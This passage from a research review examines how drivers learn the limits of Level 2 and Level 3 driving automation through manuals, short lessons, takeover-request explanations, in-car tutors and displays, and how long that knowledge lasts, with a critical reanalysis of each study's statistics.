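Practice on an ordinary computer can also help if people have to answer questions and then learn whether they were right. Ebadi (2020), in *Improving Drivers' Behaviour When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, designed a program that let drivers make mistakes with a Level 2 system, explained each mistake, and had them try again until they got it right. In a simulator, these drivers took control more successfully than drivers who had read a user manual or completed an unrelated training program. They were also more aware of the situation when the system reached its limits.

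Feinauer, Groh and Petzoldt (2022), in *Driver Instruction for Automated Vehicles*, tested which features of a lesson make it more effective. In an online study, 193 people read two pages about a car with Level 2 and Level 3 functions. One group answered a yes/no question after each section and got feedback. Another could choose the order of the sections, a third had both features, and a fourth had neither. Feedback made people more interested in learning, but choosing the order did not.

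Everyone took a knowledge test of 36 statements straight after reading and again two weeks later. The feedback group scored higher overall than the group that only read (p = .03). Knowledge declined over the two weeks, and the feedback group appeared to forget less, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .06). The group that received feedback and also chose the order did no better than the group that only read. This casts doubt on how reliable the effect of feedback is, unless choosing the order somehow cancelled the benefit.

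The researchers also showed people pictures from the driver's seat and asked what the car would do and how to react. Straight after the lesson, the group that had only read a clear description got about half of these questions right (7.4 of 15), and the feedback group got 8.2, which was not significantly more. Questions about statements may help drivers remember them, but drivers would get practice in applying the limits if they were asked about scenes.

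The same research group later turned the instruction into a game because they expected more motivated drivers to learn better. In a simulator study of 65 people, the game improved motivation, mental models and how drivers relied on the system. Points and levels may help people finish a lesson, but the game has to reward correct predictions. A game that rewarded only fast takeovers could teach drivers to take over when they don't need to.

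### Why studies of manuals disagree

Two studies that gave drivers very different tasks appear to contradict each other on whether manuals help. *User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) found that a manual helped drivers, while *Should I take over?* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2019) found that the kind of information a manual contains did not clearly help.

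Forster and colleagues gave each driver basic information, a manual or an interactive tutorial, then asked them to switch between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. The researchers rated each attempt from 1 (no problem) to 5 (the driver needed help). The published averages are multiples of one eighth, which implies eight drivers per group.

| Task | Basic information | Manual | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
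| Manual driving to Level 3 | 3.50 | 1.88 | 3.00 |
| Manual driving to Level 2 | 3.38 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Level 2 to Level 3 | 2.87 | 2.63 | 1.38 |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.87 |

The manual and the tutorial each clearly helped with two of the four tasks, but only one task was common to both. Both also taught people the conditions for switching the system on. On a seven-point scale, agreement that Level 3 had a speed limit averaged 4.00 with basic information, 6.27 with the manual and 6.12 with the tutorial. The manual was better at teaching that Level 3 was unavailable on some roads, and the tutorial that the car had to be keeping its lane.

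Boelhouwer and colleagues had 28 participants sit in a simulator and watch videos of a Level 2 car driving itself through a city. Half had read about the system's functions and limits, and the rest had received no information. All of them pressed a button whenever they thought the car could no longer handle the situation. The researchers based the correct answers on the same descriptions that the informed group had read, yet reading them did not appear to help that group decide correctly.

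A third experiment shows that manuals can help drivers make decisions as well as operate a system. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, gave 45 drivers no training, a manual, or their video course, which included an acronym for the steps in switching the automation on. In a simulator, both trained groups made better decisions than the untrained group about when to switch it on. Drivers who had taken the course found these decisions easier than those who had read the manual, and better understood when the system could be used.

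| | Forster and colleagues | Boelhouwer and colleagues | Merriman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per group | 8 | about 14 | 15 |
| Comparison group | Basic information | No information | No training |
| Task | Switch between levels of automation | Judge when a car already driving itself can't cope | Decide whether to switch the automation on |
| Measure | Ratings of errors and hesitation | Correct button presses | Decisions in five simulated scenes |
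| Effect of the manual | Better on two of four tasks | No clear benefit | Better decisions |

The manual seems to help when drivers can see, on the road or the dashboard, a condition that it names. A driver who has read "do not use in heavy rain" can apply this when it is raining heavily. The drivers in Boelhouwer and colleagues' study had to use general limits to judge a busy street while the scene kept changing. Drivers may also have known from ordinary driving which scenes looked dangerous, so those given no information could do almost as well.

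Chance may also explain the disagreement. With 14 people per group, Boelhouwer and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Forster and colleagues' groups were even smaller, so their exact ratings are uncertain.

All three experiments also tested manuals right after people had read them. In Merriman and colleagues' online study, only 28% of drivers said they had read the whole manual for their own car. Manufacturers should still provide a manual so that drivers can look up a limit or a symbol, but they can't rely on it alone to teach drivers before their first drive.

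### A ten-minute lesson

The Level 3 car in Matsuo and colleagues' simulator has only two limits: curves with a radius under 230 m and visibility under 40 m. Drivers could learn these in a dealer's showroom with a screen, a steering wheel and pedals.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00–1:00 | The instructor explains the driver's duties: "On the highway, the car steers and controls its speed. You may look away, but you must stay awake and in your seat, and take over when it asks." |
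| 1:00–2:30 | The driver hears the request twice and learns how much time it allows. The instructor then gives the order of actions: look at the road, take the wheel, steer or brake as needed, and only then wonder why the car asked. |
| 2:30–5:30 | The driver watches six short scenes. After each one, the driver says whether the car will make a request and why, and gets the correct answer. |
| 5:30–9:00 | The driver practises four takeovers and gets feedback after each one. |
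| 9:00–10:00 | The driver answers questions about two new scenes and one question about duties, without help. |

Three of the six scenes should include a request, so that a driver can't do well by always giving the same answer.

| Scene | Will the car make a request? |
|---|---|
| Clear weather, sharp curve | Yes, because of the curve |
| Clear weather, gentle curve | No |
| Thick fog, straight road | Yes, because of the fog |
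| Thin fog, straight road | No |
| Thin fog, sharp curve | Yes, because of the curve |
| Thin fog, gentle curve | No |

The fifth scene addresses the mistake of blaming thin fog for a request that the curve caused. The sixth checks that drivers don't expect a request just because two minor difficulties occur together. The instructor should mention the figures of 230 m and 40 m, but drivers need to remember what the scenes look like more than the numbers, since the system times the request automatically.

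Two of the four practice takeovers should be for a curve and one for fog. The fourth should have no visible cause, such as a sensor fault, so that the driver practises acting before knowing the reason. During at least two of them, the driver should be reading something on a phone, because a Level 3 driver is likely to be doing that when a takeover request comes. A short checklist can also help. According to the RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020), experienced drivers whose training included one behaved in a more measured way in a Level 3 simulator and understood the car's abilities and limits better than drivers without the training.

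In the final minute, the instructor could ask, "There is thick fog on a gentle curve. What will the car do?" and "The car is driving, the road is clear and there has been no request. Do you have to watch the road?" Someone who answers yes to the second question has learned the Level 2 duty and needs to be corrected before leaving. If time is short, the instructor should cut down the practice first and keep the explanations of the request and the scenes, since Zhou and colleagues found large benefits from those explanations alone.

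Nobody has tested this lesson. A fair test would compare it with ten minutes of reading the same facts and with no training. Researchers should measure how drivers respond to their first takeover request, whether they take over unnecessarily, and how well they predict takeover requests in new scenes. The test would need about 25 people per group to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations.

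The same script would be dangerous in a Level 2 car. The instructor would instead have to tell the driver to watch the road constantly, and some practice failures should come without warning.

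## Teaching drivers while they drive

A driver taught in the showroom may not encounter thick fog or a sharp curve until months later. An educational HMI, an in-vehicle interface designed to teach during use, can explain a limit just after each time the car reaches it. But drivers have little attention to spare at those moments.

### The cause first, the reason later

Matsuo and colleagues deal with this by splitting the explanation in two. In their simulated Level 3 car, a takeover on a sharp curve goes as follows:

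1. Ten seconds before the car reaches its limit, the driver hears the cause along with the request: "Sharp curve, take over!" The message plays twice and lasts four seconds.
2. The driver takes over and steers through the curve.
3. The driver switches the automation back on when it seems safe. In the experiment, drivers did this about 35 seconds after taking over.
4. Five seconds later, the driver hears the reason and the threshold in a ten-second message. It explains that the system has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles ahead in curves with a radius under 230 m.

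After thick fog, the message gives the threshold of 40 m of visibility instead.

Drivers benefit immediately from being told what the car cannot handle, because a driver who sees both thin fog and a curve learns which one is the problem. Explaining why the car cannot handle it doesn't help with steering, and would take up the whole ten seconds before the limit, in which the car covers 222 m. Drivers also need time afterwards to regain steady control. When they switch the automation back on, they show that they think the difficult part is over, and at Level 3 they are then free to listen.

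The disadvantage of waiting is that the driver has to connect the message with an event from about 40 seconds earlier. A driver who keeps driving manually doesn't hear the message at all.

### The experiment

Matsuo and colleagues randomly assigned 45 people aged 22 to 28, none of whom had used automated driving, to three equal groups. The first group heard only "Take over!", the second also heard the cause, and the third heard the cause and later the reason. All participants first read the same manual, which gave both thresholds. It also listed limits that never came up, such as icy roads and tunnel entrances, so that the two that mattered would not stand out. Everyone then drove the same 14 trials in the same order.

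| Trials | Fog | Road | Request to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 6, 9 | Thin | Sharp curve (160–180 m) | Yes, for the curve |
| 2, 4, 8 | Thin | Gentle curve (280–330 m) | No |
| 3, 5, 7 | Thick | Gentle curve (290–320 m) | Yes, for the fog |
| 10 | None | Sharp curve (150 m) | Yes, for the curve |
| 11 | Thick | Straight | Yes, for the fog |
| 12 | None | Gentle curve (330 m) | No |
| 13 | Thin | Straight | No |
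| 14 | None | Sharp curve (150 m) | Should come, but fails |

The first nine trials each contain two possible causes, so drivers can learn by comparing trials. A driver who hears "sharp curve" in thin fog, and then hears nothing in thin fog on a gentle curve, can work out that thin fog is harmless.

In the last trial, the car approaches a sharp curve in silence and the automation switches off at its limit. A driver who does nothing hits the guardrail about 1.5 seconds later. After this trial, everyone rated their workload and took a 13-item test on what the system could handle.

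The table gives the results. The paper plots the average takeover times without printing them, but its test statistics imply the values shown here.

| | Request only | Request and cause | Request, cause and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median test score (of 13) | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Average takeover in the last trial | 1.0 s after switch-off | 0.3 s after switch-off | 1.4 s before switch-off |
| Took over before switch-off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
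| Collisions | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The collision counts (7, 6 and 1) come from the labels on a bar chart. The first count is probably 7 rather than 8, because an exact test gives the paper's reported value of p = .044 if it is 7, but .018 if it is 8.

Test scores differed significantly between every pair of groups. A randomly chosen driver who had heard the reasons would outscore one who had heard only the request about 86% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Workload did not differ significantly (p = .43), although 15 people per group may be too few to detect a moderate increase.

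Drivers who heard the full explanation also took control 2.4 seconds earlier in the last trial than those who heard only the request (p = .005), a difference of about 54 m.

It is less certain how much of this came from the reason. Hearing the cause alone improved test scores but barely changed what drivers did when the request failed. Adding the reason appears to have made a large difference, but the differences between those two groups in takeover time (p = .07) and collisions (p = .08, exact test) were not quite significant. The clearest sign of an effect is that 12 drivers who also heard the reason took over before switch-off, compared with 5 who heard only the cause (p = .025, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

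### What the test shows about understanding

Matsuo and colleagues conclude that repeated use of the interface helps drivers understand the system's limits. Their test is weak evidence for this, because people could do well on it without knowing much.

Each item described one of the 13 scenes the driver had just been through, and the driver answered whether the system could drive in it. The right answer was "no" for eight scenes, so someone who answered "no" every time would score 8, only one point below the median of the group that heard only the request. A driver who wrongly believed that the system could never drive in fog, but was right about everything else, would score 9.

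The items also revealed the thresholds. Each one labelled the fog as thin or thick, stated whether visibility was above or below 40 m, and labelled each curve as sharp or gentle. A driver who had learned only to associate the words "sharp" and "thick" with trouble would get full marks, and two of the groups had heard these words with every request.

Drivers also never saw a curve near the threshold. Every sharp curve had a radius of 180 m or less and every gentle one at least 280 m, so a driver who thought the limit was 200 m or 270 m would never have been wrong.

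The group that heard the reasons also had more exposure to the right answers, because they heard a threshold eight times, four times for each limit, whereas the others had only read it in the manual. Their advantage may have come from understanding why the system fails, from hearing the threshold repeated, or from being reminded that the system has limits. Teaching and testing also took place in a single two-hour visit, so high scores may partly reflect what drivers had heard minutes before.

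### What the surprise failure adds

The last trial is better evidence because drivers had to act without a question or request to prompt them. In the groups that hadn't heard the reasons, 21 of the 30 drivers were still waiting when the automation switched off.

But a driver who distrusted the automation everywhere would also have passed this trial and scored 8 on the test. To rule out general distrust as the explanation, the researchers would need to compare how often each group took over unnecessarily on the gentle curves and in thin fog. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

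The failure also happened in a scene drivers already knew, because trial 10 had the same clear weather and a curve of the same radius. They had no other task, so they could watch the road the whole time.

Across all 45 drivers, those with higher test scores tended to take over earlier (rank correlation 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.58). This is similar to the correlations that Gaspar and colleagues found for cruise control, and it has the same weakness of pooling groups that had been taught differently. Drivers also took the test after the failure, so a driver who had just hit a guardrail on a sharp curve may have learned the answer to the item on sharp curves from the crash.

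A stronger experiment would give the test before the failure and use scenes the driver has not seen, such as a road where snow covers the lane markings. To separate the effect of hearing the reason from the effect of repetition, one group could hear only the threshold after each takeover, and another could hear an unrelated message of the same length. If hearing the reason cut collisions from 40% to 20%, researchers would need about 79 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

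### Other evidence on timing

Körber and colleagues had already tried explaining takeovers afterwards. According to Matsuo and colleagues, that explanation came 14 seconds after the takeover request and covered the request's cause and effect, but not the limit behind it. In Matsuo and colleagues' simulator, a message with the same delay would start four seconds after the car reached its limit, when the driver might still be in the curve.

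The explanation made people feel they understood the system better, but it did not change their trust or acceptance. Körber and colleagues didn't check whether the understanding was correct. Neither experiment compared early and late explanations, so the argument for waiting until the automation is back on depends mainly on what drivers can attend to.

*When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) offers some support for waiting. In the study, 41 people rode as passengers in a simulated Level 4 car. In one condition, the car announced every event immediately. In the other, it announced an emergency vehicle immediately, delayed two messages by 20 seconds, and stayed silent about three events. People found the selective version much less intrusive, rating interruption at 2.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.7 for the other.

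Passengers rated the two delayed messages as more appropriate than immediate ones, and about as useful. Silence also reduced interruption, but passengers rated it as less useful in all three cases, and some said that speech reassured them that the car had noticed the event. People who trusted automated vehicles more at the start were more comfortable with silence.

These results suggest that an explanation can be delayed without annoying people or seeming pointless. But the passengers never had to take control, and Hamid and colleagues measured opinions and pupil size, not knowledge of the car's limits.

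*Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) compared a basic and an explanatory interface for Level 3 takeovers, using 64 people in a simulator. With the explanatory interface, people did not take over significantly faster, but their steering varied 58% less and their trust and sense of safety were sharply higher. The researchers suggest that the interface may have calibrated trust, but the published description includes no test of what drivers understood.

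In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) tested eight ways of presenting abstract information at a takeover against a version with none, in an online study of 225 people. Participants rated the information favourably, but it did not improve their measured awareness of the situation.

### Tutors in the car

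A takeover message explains only the limits that the car reaches. A tutor can cover the rest by introducing each function and coaching the driver through it. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) describes a tutor built for a simulated Level 2 car with five functions. It used speech and pictures projected on the windscreen.

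The tutor introduced each function on an empty, straight road. Before a relevant situation, such as fog, it reminded the driver what the system could or couldn't do, but it never told the driver to switch the automation on or off. Afterwards, on a quiet stretch, it explained whether the driver's decision had been right. A researcher triggered this feedback by hand, so the study tested the teaching method and not whether a car could judge drivers' decisions by itself.

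Nineteen people drove ten scenes with the tutor, and another 19 drove the same scenes after reading a brochure for ten minutes. In the five scenes that the automation could not handle, tutored drivers wrongly left it on 13 times and brochure readers 27 times. In the fog scene, tutored drivers took over with 11.3 seconds to spare, and brochure readers with 3.5. Overall, tutored drivers made 46 wrong decisions and brochure readers made 65, out of about 190 decisions in each group. This difference was of borderline significance (p = .050) in a model that accounted for repeated decisions by the same driver.

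However, the tutor was still giving reminders during these scenes. A driver who hears that the cameras work badly in fog just before reaching a fog bank can make the right decision without having learned anything. A better test of learning came after a ten-minute break, when both groups drove eight more scenes without the tutor. The tutored group made 26 wrong decisions and the brochure group made 32, not a significant difference. The tutor clearly helped drivers while it was prompting them, but the study doesn't show that it taught them more than a brochure did.

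Tutoring may also have made people too cautious. In a final session two weeks later, with 11 drivers left in each group, the tutored drivers took over unnecessarily 15 times and the others 7 times. Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest that the tutor's repeated emphasis on limits made drivers quicker to judge a scene unsafe. If so, tutoring would reduce dangerous reliance without making drivers better at telling safe scenes from unsafe ones.

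Feinauer's research group, which had tested lessons with feedback and games, also built a tutorial for a driver's first drive. In a study of 32 people, learning during the drive was as efficient as learning beforehand, and it improved acceptance and how drivers interacted with the car. With so few people, a modest difference in learning could have gone unnoticed. But if the two are roughly equal, a tutorial during the drive has the advantage of reaching buyers who skip the manual.

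### Letting drivers ask

A car could also let drivers ask their own questions. Rukonić, Pungu Mwange and Kieffer tested this in *Teaching Drivers about ADAS using Spoken Dialogue*, a Wizard of Oz study in which two hidden people chose the voice assistant's answers. They ran four rounds with about six drivers each, improving the assistant after every round.

Drivers liked the assistant but seldom knew what to ask. One said it was "not easy to find questions". In the third round, the assistant started most of the conversations. Participants talked to it more in the fourth round, when the researchers gave them a list of tasks to complete with its help.

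Most drivers still did not understand the systems accurately. Early on, some thought the car had no lane keeping because the steering wheel did not turn by itself, and they kept steering while it was active. On the quiz, drivers found it harder to recognise false statements than true ones. Rukonić and colleagues point out that many of the false statements concerned borderline situations, such as whether the car would stop for an object on the road. Drivers could only have found out by risking a crash. A tutor therefore has to bring up these limits itself, because drivers will not ask about them.

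Large language models make this kind of conversation easier to build. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), people drove more steadily with a ChatGPT-based assistant than in the other two conditions, which the researchers had not expected. Drivers asked it about things like overtaking and the penalty for running a red light. The study did not set out to teach them the limits of automation. *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on safety. One experiment found that an assistant's conversational style affects how much it distracts drivers, so a natural style is not necessarily safe. Another found that conversation helped drivers stay alert during monotonous automated driving. An assistant that teaches would also have to give the right thresholds for the particular car, and it could speak fluently and still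 get them wrong.

### Displays of limits and of what the car sees

Drivers can learn continuously from displays, without spoken instruction. In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) tested a display that showed how close a Level 2 car was to its limits. A cloud on the instrument panel turned yellow, then grew and turned red, with a symbol for the cause and a short instruction. Sounds and steering-wheel vibrations signalled when the system handed back control. Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used either this interface or a basic one in three weekly sessions.

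The drivers rated their agreement with 12 statements about the system, and the researchers scored each answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy. Drivers who used the richer display scored significantly higher than the others on two statements. They averaged 6.2 versus 4.3 on whether the system works in any bend, and 3.8 versus 2.0 on whether cruise control can slow enough for any vehicle ahead.

The improvement in the second result was significant, but the better group's score of 3.8 was below the midpoint, so that group still leaned towards the wrong answer. If the display had no effect and the answers were independent, two or more of the 12 comparisons would reach significance about 12% of the time. The advantage did not grow between the first and last sessions, so the display did not speed up learning, contrary to the researchers' expectation.

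How long the information stayed on screen may have affected whether drivers' beliefs improved. Beliefs improved for bends and traffic jams, where the information appeared for about 20 seconds beforehand and 8 seconds respectively, but not for fog or missing lane markings, where it appeared for only 3 seconds. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers may not have had time to read it.

Drivers with the display kept closer to the centre of their lane than the other group in fog, where their beliefs were no more accurate, but not in bends, where their beliefs were more accurate. They also reported a higher workload, and their trust rose more between the first and last sessions.

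In *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (Yang, Inoue and colleagues, 2021), a head-up display drew a box around every object that a simulated Level 2 system recognised. The system could recognise cars, buses and lorries, but not motorcycles or traffic cones, so drivers could learn its limits by noticing which objects had no box.

After two drives, the drivers with the display were better than those without it at judging whether the system recognised motorcycles. The two groups also differed in their answers about bicycles, which never appeared, so some drivers may have generalised from motorcycles. But the groups did not differ significantly on whether the system worked safely around cones. Cones had suddenly appeared in everyone's lane during one of the drives, and the researchers suggest that the drivers without the display learned from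 that. The display may therefore be most useful for teaching drivers about dangers they have not yet faced.

The display, which taught drivers of a Level 2 car about missed objects, did not help them intervene sooner when a car pulled out or cones blocked the lane. Some of the 18 participants said they had been looking at the display when the danger appeared, so this kind of teaching can also distract drivers from the objects it covers.

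### Previewing the car's behaviour

Drivers can most safely learn what the automation would do while somebody else is driving or while they are in full control themselves. *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors* (Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell, 2021) proposes running the automation in the background while the driver steers. The driver hears or sees what the automation would do and what might happen as a result, but the automation doesn't move the car. A driver could see, for example, how the system would handle an awkward junction on the way to work.

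Their test was much more limited. Ten people watched a three-minute video of the automation changing lanes, half of them with previews and half without. They then predicted when it would change lanes in eight new scenes. The preview group's average error was 0.67 seconds, compared with 1.09 seconds for the other group.

This result is hard to interpret because the researchers weighted each error by the person's confidence, and the preview group was less confident (0.55 compared with 0.78). If they multiplied errors by confidence without rescaling, lower confidence alone would account for most of the difference. The published averages and spreads also imply a weaker result than reported, about p = .07 on a two-sided test. The idea deserves a proper trial that measures unweighted errors and includes scenes in which the automation fails.

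### Choosing what to explain, when and how often

A takeover request should name its cause. Matsuo and colleagues' results support this, as does an experiment they cite by Wright and colleagues, in which drivers who heard "crosswalk ahead" were more likely to avoid a crash than those who heard only a request to take over. Adding "scan for pedestrians" made the message less effective, which is a good reason to keep it short. The later message should give the threshold and the reason. The evidence for giving both is promising, but no group heard only one of them. Messages should also mention what the system can handle, because tutored drivers may otherwise become too cautious.

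At Level 3, drivers should hear the reason only after they have switched the automation back on. This timing had good results, but the experiment didn't test any other. At Level 2, where the driver must always watch the road, a tutor should wait for a quiet stretch or until the car is parked. Some of Rukonić and colleagues' participants said they would prefer to learn the theory at a red light or when not driving at all.

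Speech suits the request because the driver may not be looking at a screen. Matsuo and colleagues cite a study of 101 people in which drivers reacted faster to sounds and vibrations than to visual requests. Adding speech to a beep made people like the warning more but did not make them respond faster, so speech is useful for what it can explain. Displays are better for information that changes continuously, such as which objects the car has recognised. They should be simple enough to read at a glance, and designers should measure how long drivers look away from the road.

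**Repetition.** Matsuo and colleagues tested drivers only after they had heard all four explanations of each limit, so the experiment can't show how many explanations they needed. According to research that Boelhouwer and colleagues cite, learning about these systems levels off after about five interactions or 3.5 hours of use. Rare limits need a different approach, because a driver in a dry region may go a year without encountering thick fog. Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest explaining a rare limit in a similar but more common situation, such as mentioning thick fog when the car drives through light mist.

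Drivers get tired of being told what they already know. One of Rukonić and colleagues' participants asked what the point was of telling him he had avoided an accident. None of these studies tested a rule for when to stop teaching, but a reasonable one would depend on what the driver does. The table gives an example for a Level 3 car.

| Situation | What the driver hears |
|---|---|
| First three requests for a particular limit | The cause with the request, then the reason and threshold once the automation is back on |
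| Later requests for the same limit | The cause only |
| The driver takes over late, or takes over when the car could have coped | A short explanation once the automation is back on |
| A software update changes a limit | The new threshold before the next automated drive, then three full explanations |
| The driver asks why | The reason and threshold |

The number three is a guess, and researchers could improve on it by asking drivers to predict the car's behaviour after each explanation. The request should always include the cause, because this adds only two seconds and even a driver who knows every limit may have been reading when the car reached one.

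## Testing whether the effects last

Researchers have usually tested drivers and pedestrians within minutes or hours of teaching them. But drivers may not need what they learned until months later. By then they may have forgotten it, uneventful driving may have changed what they expect, or a software update may have made the lesson wrong.

Whether knowledge lasts is really three questions, and each needs its own comparison.

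| Question | Comparison that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does taught knowledge survive a delay? | Trained and untrained people, soon after the lesson and again later |
| Does experience correct a wrong start? | People who begin with right and wrong beliefs, as they use the system |
| Does knowledge of rarely met limits fade? | The same people's answers about limits they have met and limits they haven't |

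In most of the longer studies, people used the system throughout. These studies can show how experience affects a driver's beliefs, but not whether the effects of a lesson would have lasted without that experience.

### Correcting a wrong start

Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 people one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control. Seventeen read a correct description, 17 read an idealised one that left out the system's problems, and 17 read a wrong one that added problems that never occurred. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, reports the results.

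As they drove, the two misinformed groups came to hold much the same beliefs as the correctly informed group, and their behaviour changed too. The researchers counted how often drivers completed a visual side task, reasoning that a driver who expects trouble will neglect the task. Correctly informed drivers completed the task less often wherever the system might reach a limit. Drivers who had read the idealised description did so only after a failure had surprised them.

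So experience can correct drivers' mistaken expectations, but on a real road they might first discover the mistake in a crash. Trust and acceptance also fell steadily in the group given the idealised description and did not recover. They rose in the correctly informed group, which met the same failures but expected them. The group that had read about imaginary problems started with less trust, which then rose in the same way. Beggiato concludes that manufacturers should not hide problems and that more information is better in the long run.

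By the second drive, members of that last group had already become less watchful where they had expected the imaginary problems. They were right to relax, but a driver can't tell a limit that doesn't exist from one that hasn't come up yet, so drivers could also stop believing in real limits.

Experience doesn't always correct a false belief, either. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi, Stanton and colleagues had 15 students drive a simulator with adaptive cruise control for five minutes a day over ten days. The system always worked for five students, failed on half the days for another five, and failed every day for the other five by suddenly accelerating above 50 mph. After each drive, the students arranged sticky notes into a diagram of how the system worked. Two of the notes, satellite navigation and an "anti-crash control system", did not belong in the diagram.

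A third of the diagrams included the anti-crash system, although the students had read an explicit statement in the manual that the car did not have one. When asked why, many said the car had slowed down when they came up behind another one. When they crashed, they wrote in their diaries that the anti-crash system was malfunctioning. By the tenth day, satellite navigation had almost disappeared from the diagrams, but two of the three groups still included the anti-crash system.

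The students with the reliable system had settled on an incorrect diagram by about the fourth day. Those whose system failed every day still rated their trust as moderate throughout. Five people per group is very few, and 50 minutes of driving is much less than in Beggiato and Krems's study. The error plausibly persisted because cruise control that keeps its distance looks like collision avoidance nearly all the time, so a driver who believes the system avoids collisions can dismiss the exceptions as faults.

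### Limits that drivers never meet

*Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) followed 15 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control (ACC). The drivers read the owner's manual and then drove the same route on a real road ten times within two months.

Their learning, trust and acceptance followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional improvement. If E is the amount still to learn after N drives, then:

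E = a × N^(−b)

Here a is the amount left after the first drive, and b sets how fast the driver learns. If each doubling of the number of drives removed 30% of what is left (an invented figure), going from one drive to two would cut E from 100 to 70, while going from four to eight would cut it only from 49 to 34. The drivers levelled off after the fifth drive, or 185 km and 3.5 hours at the wheel. A power law never goes completely flat, so the fifth drive is a convenient cutoff, and some learning would continue after it. The route was also the same every time. On unfamiliar roads, drivers would probably have kept meeting new situations for longer.

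The drivers' understanding did not get worse over the two months, except that limits they had read about but never encountered tended to disappear from their beliefs. This is a problem for anyone relying on a manual, because only a manual or a lesson can teach the limits that a driver rarely encounters.

The fading has two possible causes, which call for different remedies. Drivers may forget, in which case a short reminder should be enough. Or they may treat each uneventful drive as evidence that the limit isn't real, in which case a reminder would have to convince them, perhaps with a video of the failure. Beggiato and colleagues can't tell which cause was responsible, because they had no group that read the manual and then stayed away from the system for two months. Some evidence points to the second cause, because fading can start within a single session. *Mental Model Evolvement During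 Drivers' First Experience with Conditionally Automated Driving Systems* (Schwindt-Drews and Abendroth, 2025) found that 29 drivers had less complete knowledge after one motorway drive in a Level 3 car than just before it, particularly of limits they hadn't encountered on the drive.

If drivers remember the situations they encounter, one option is to expose them to more. Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure*, gave 16 people new to adaptive cruise control four simulator sessions about a week apart. Each session contained five situations that tested the system. One group faced only routine situations, such as a slow vehicle ahead, while the other also faced rare ones, such as a car straddling two lanes.

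Both groups' knowledge improved over the four sessions. The group that encountered rare situations scored higher throughout, and its score after one session was one the other group took all four to reach. That early lead is weak evidence because the study had so few people and the researchers tested knowledge only after each session, so one group may have known more at the start. The study also can't show how long the knowledge would have lasted without further practice, because participants practiced again in each session.

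### Six months with a new car

Carney and colleagues followed 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks, and 37 stayed to the end. The owners took the same assessment six times over six months and reported each week how far they had driven with the system on. The researchers gave them no lessons during that time, so the study measures what people learn by owning a car, not how well they retain training.

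| Week | Functions | Limits | Overall | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 57.5% | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 88.5% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 72.6% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 64.5% | 73.7% | 79.4% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 80.2% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 64.3% | 70.6% | 82.5% |
| 24 | 87.8% | 65.9% | 74.9% | 84.1% |

The overall score rose by 6.3 percentage points, which was not quite significant (p = .08). Knowledge of functions was high throughout. Knowledge of limits rose by 8.4 points (p = .07), nearly all of it in the first four weeks. Corrected for guessing, the share of limits that owners knew rose from 29% to 43% over half a year.

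Some of this modest gain may have come from the repeated testing rather than from driving. People who answer the same questions six times can look up the answers between tests, or start to notice on the road what the questions covered. A comparison group that took the six tests without using the system would have shown how much the testing contributed.

Confidence rose by 13.5 points (p < .001) and, unlike knowledge, kept rising after the first month. Between week 4 and week 24, owners gained 1.4 points on limits and 4.7 points in confidence.

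Carney and colleagues then sorted the owners into four groups by their final scores and confidence. The week 1 figures below come from subtracting the published changes from the final averages.

| Group at the end | People | Score, week 1 to week 24 | Confidence, week 1 to week 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and confident | 10 | 75.3% to 90.5% | 74.4% to 93.6% |
| Strong but unconfident | 8 | 62.5% to 87.5% | 72.2% to 75.0% |
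| Weak but confident | 12 | 70.6% to 67.0% | 71.3% to 89.8% |
| Weak and unconfident | 7 | 62.8% to 51.6% | 62.2% to 71.1% |

The third row is worrying because 12 of the 37 owners knew no more after six months than in their first week, but had become almost as confident as the people who knew the system best. Cruise control works on most drives, so much of their experience seemed to confirm whatever they believed.

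The table exaggerates how differently the groups learned, because the researchers sorted people by their last score. Anyone who had a good day in week 24 was more likely to land in a "strong" group and seem to have improved, while anyone who had a bad day would seem to have got worse. The researchers report that the groups' scores changed differently over time (p = .05), but the sorting would produce some of that difference even if everyone had learned at the same rate. The rise in confidence across all 37 owners does not have this problem.

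At the end, 27 of the owners drove the simulator that Gaspar and colleagues had used for their weakly and strongly trained drivers. On the assessment, the owners scored above the weak group and below the strong one (both p < .001). Their driving fell between the two groups less neatly:

- When the car ahead drifted towards the shoulder, the owners responded faster than the weak group (p = .02) and about as fast as the strong group.
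- When the car ahead revealed a slow motorcycle, they responded more slowly than the strong group (p = .02).
- At the roadworks, they did not differ significantly from either group.

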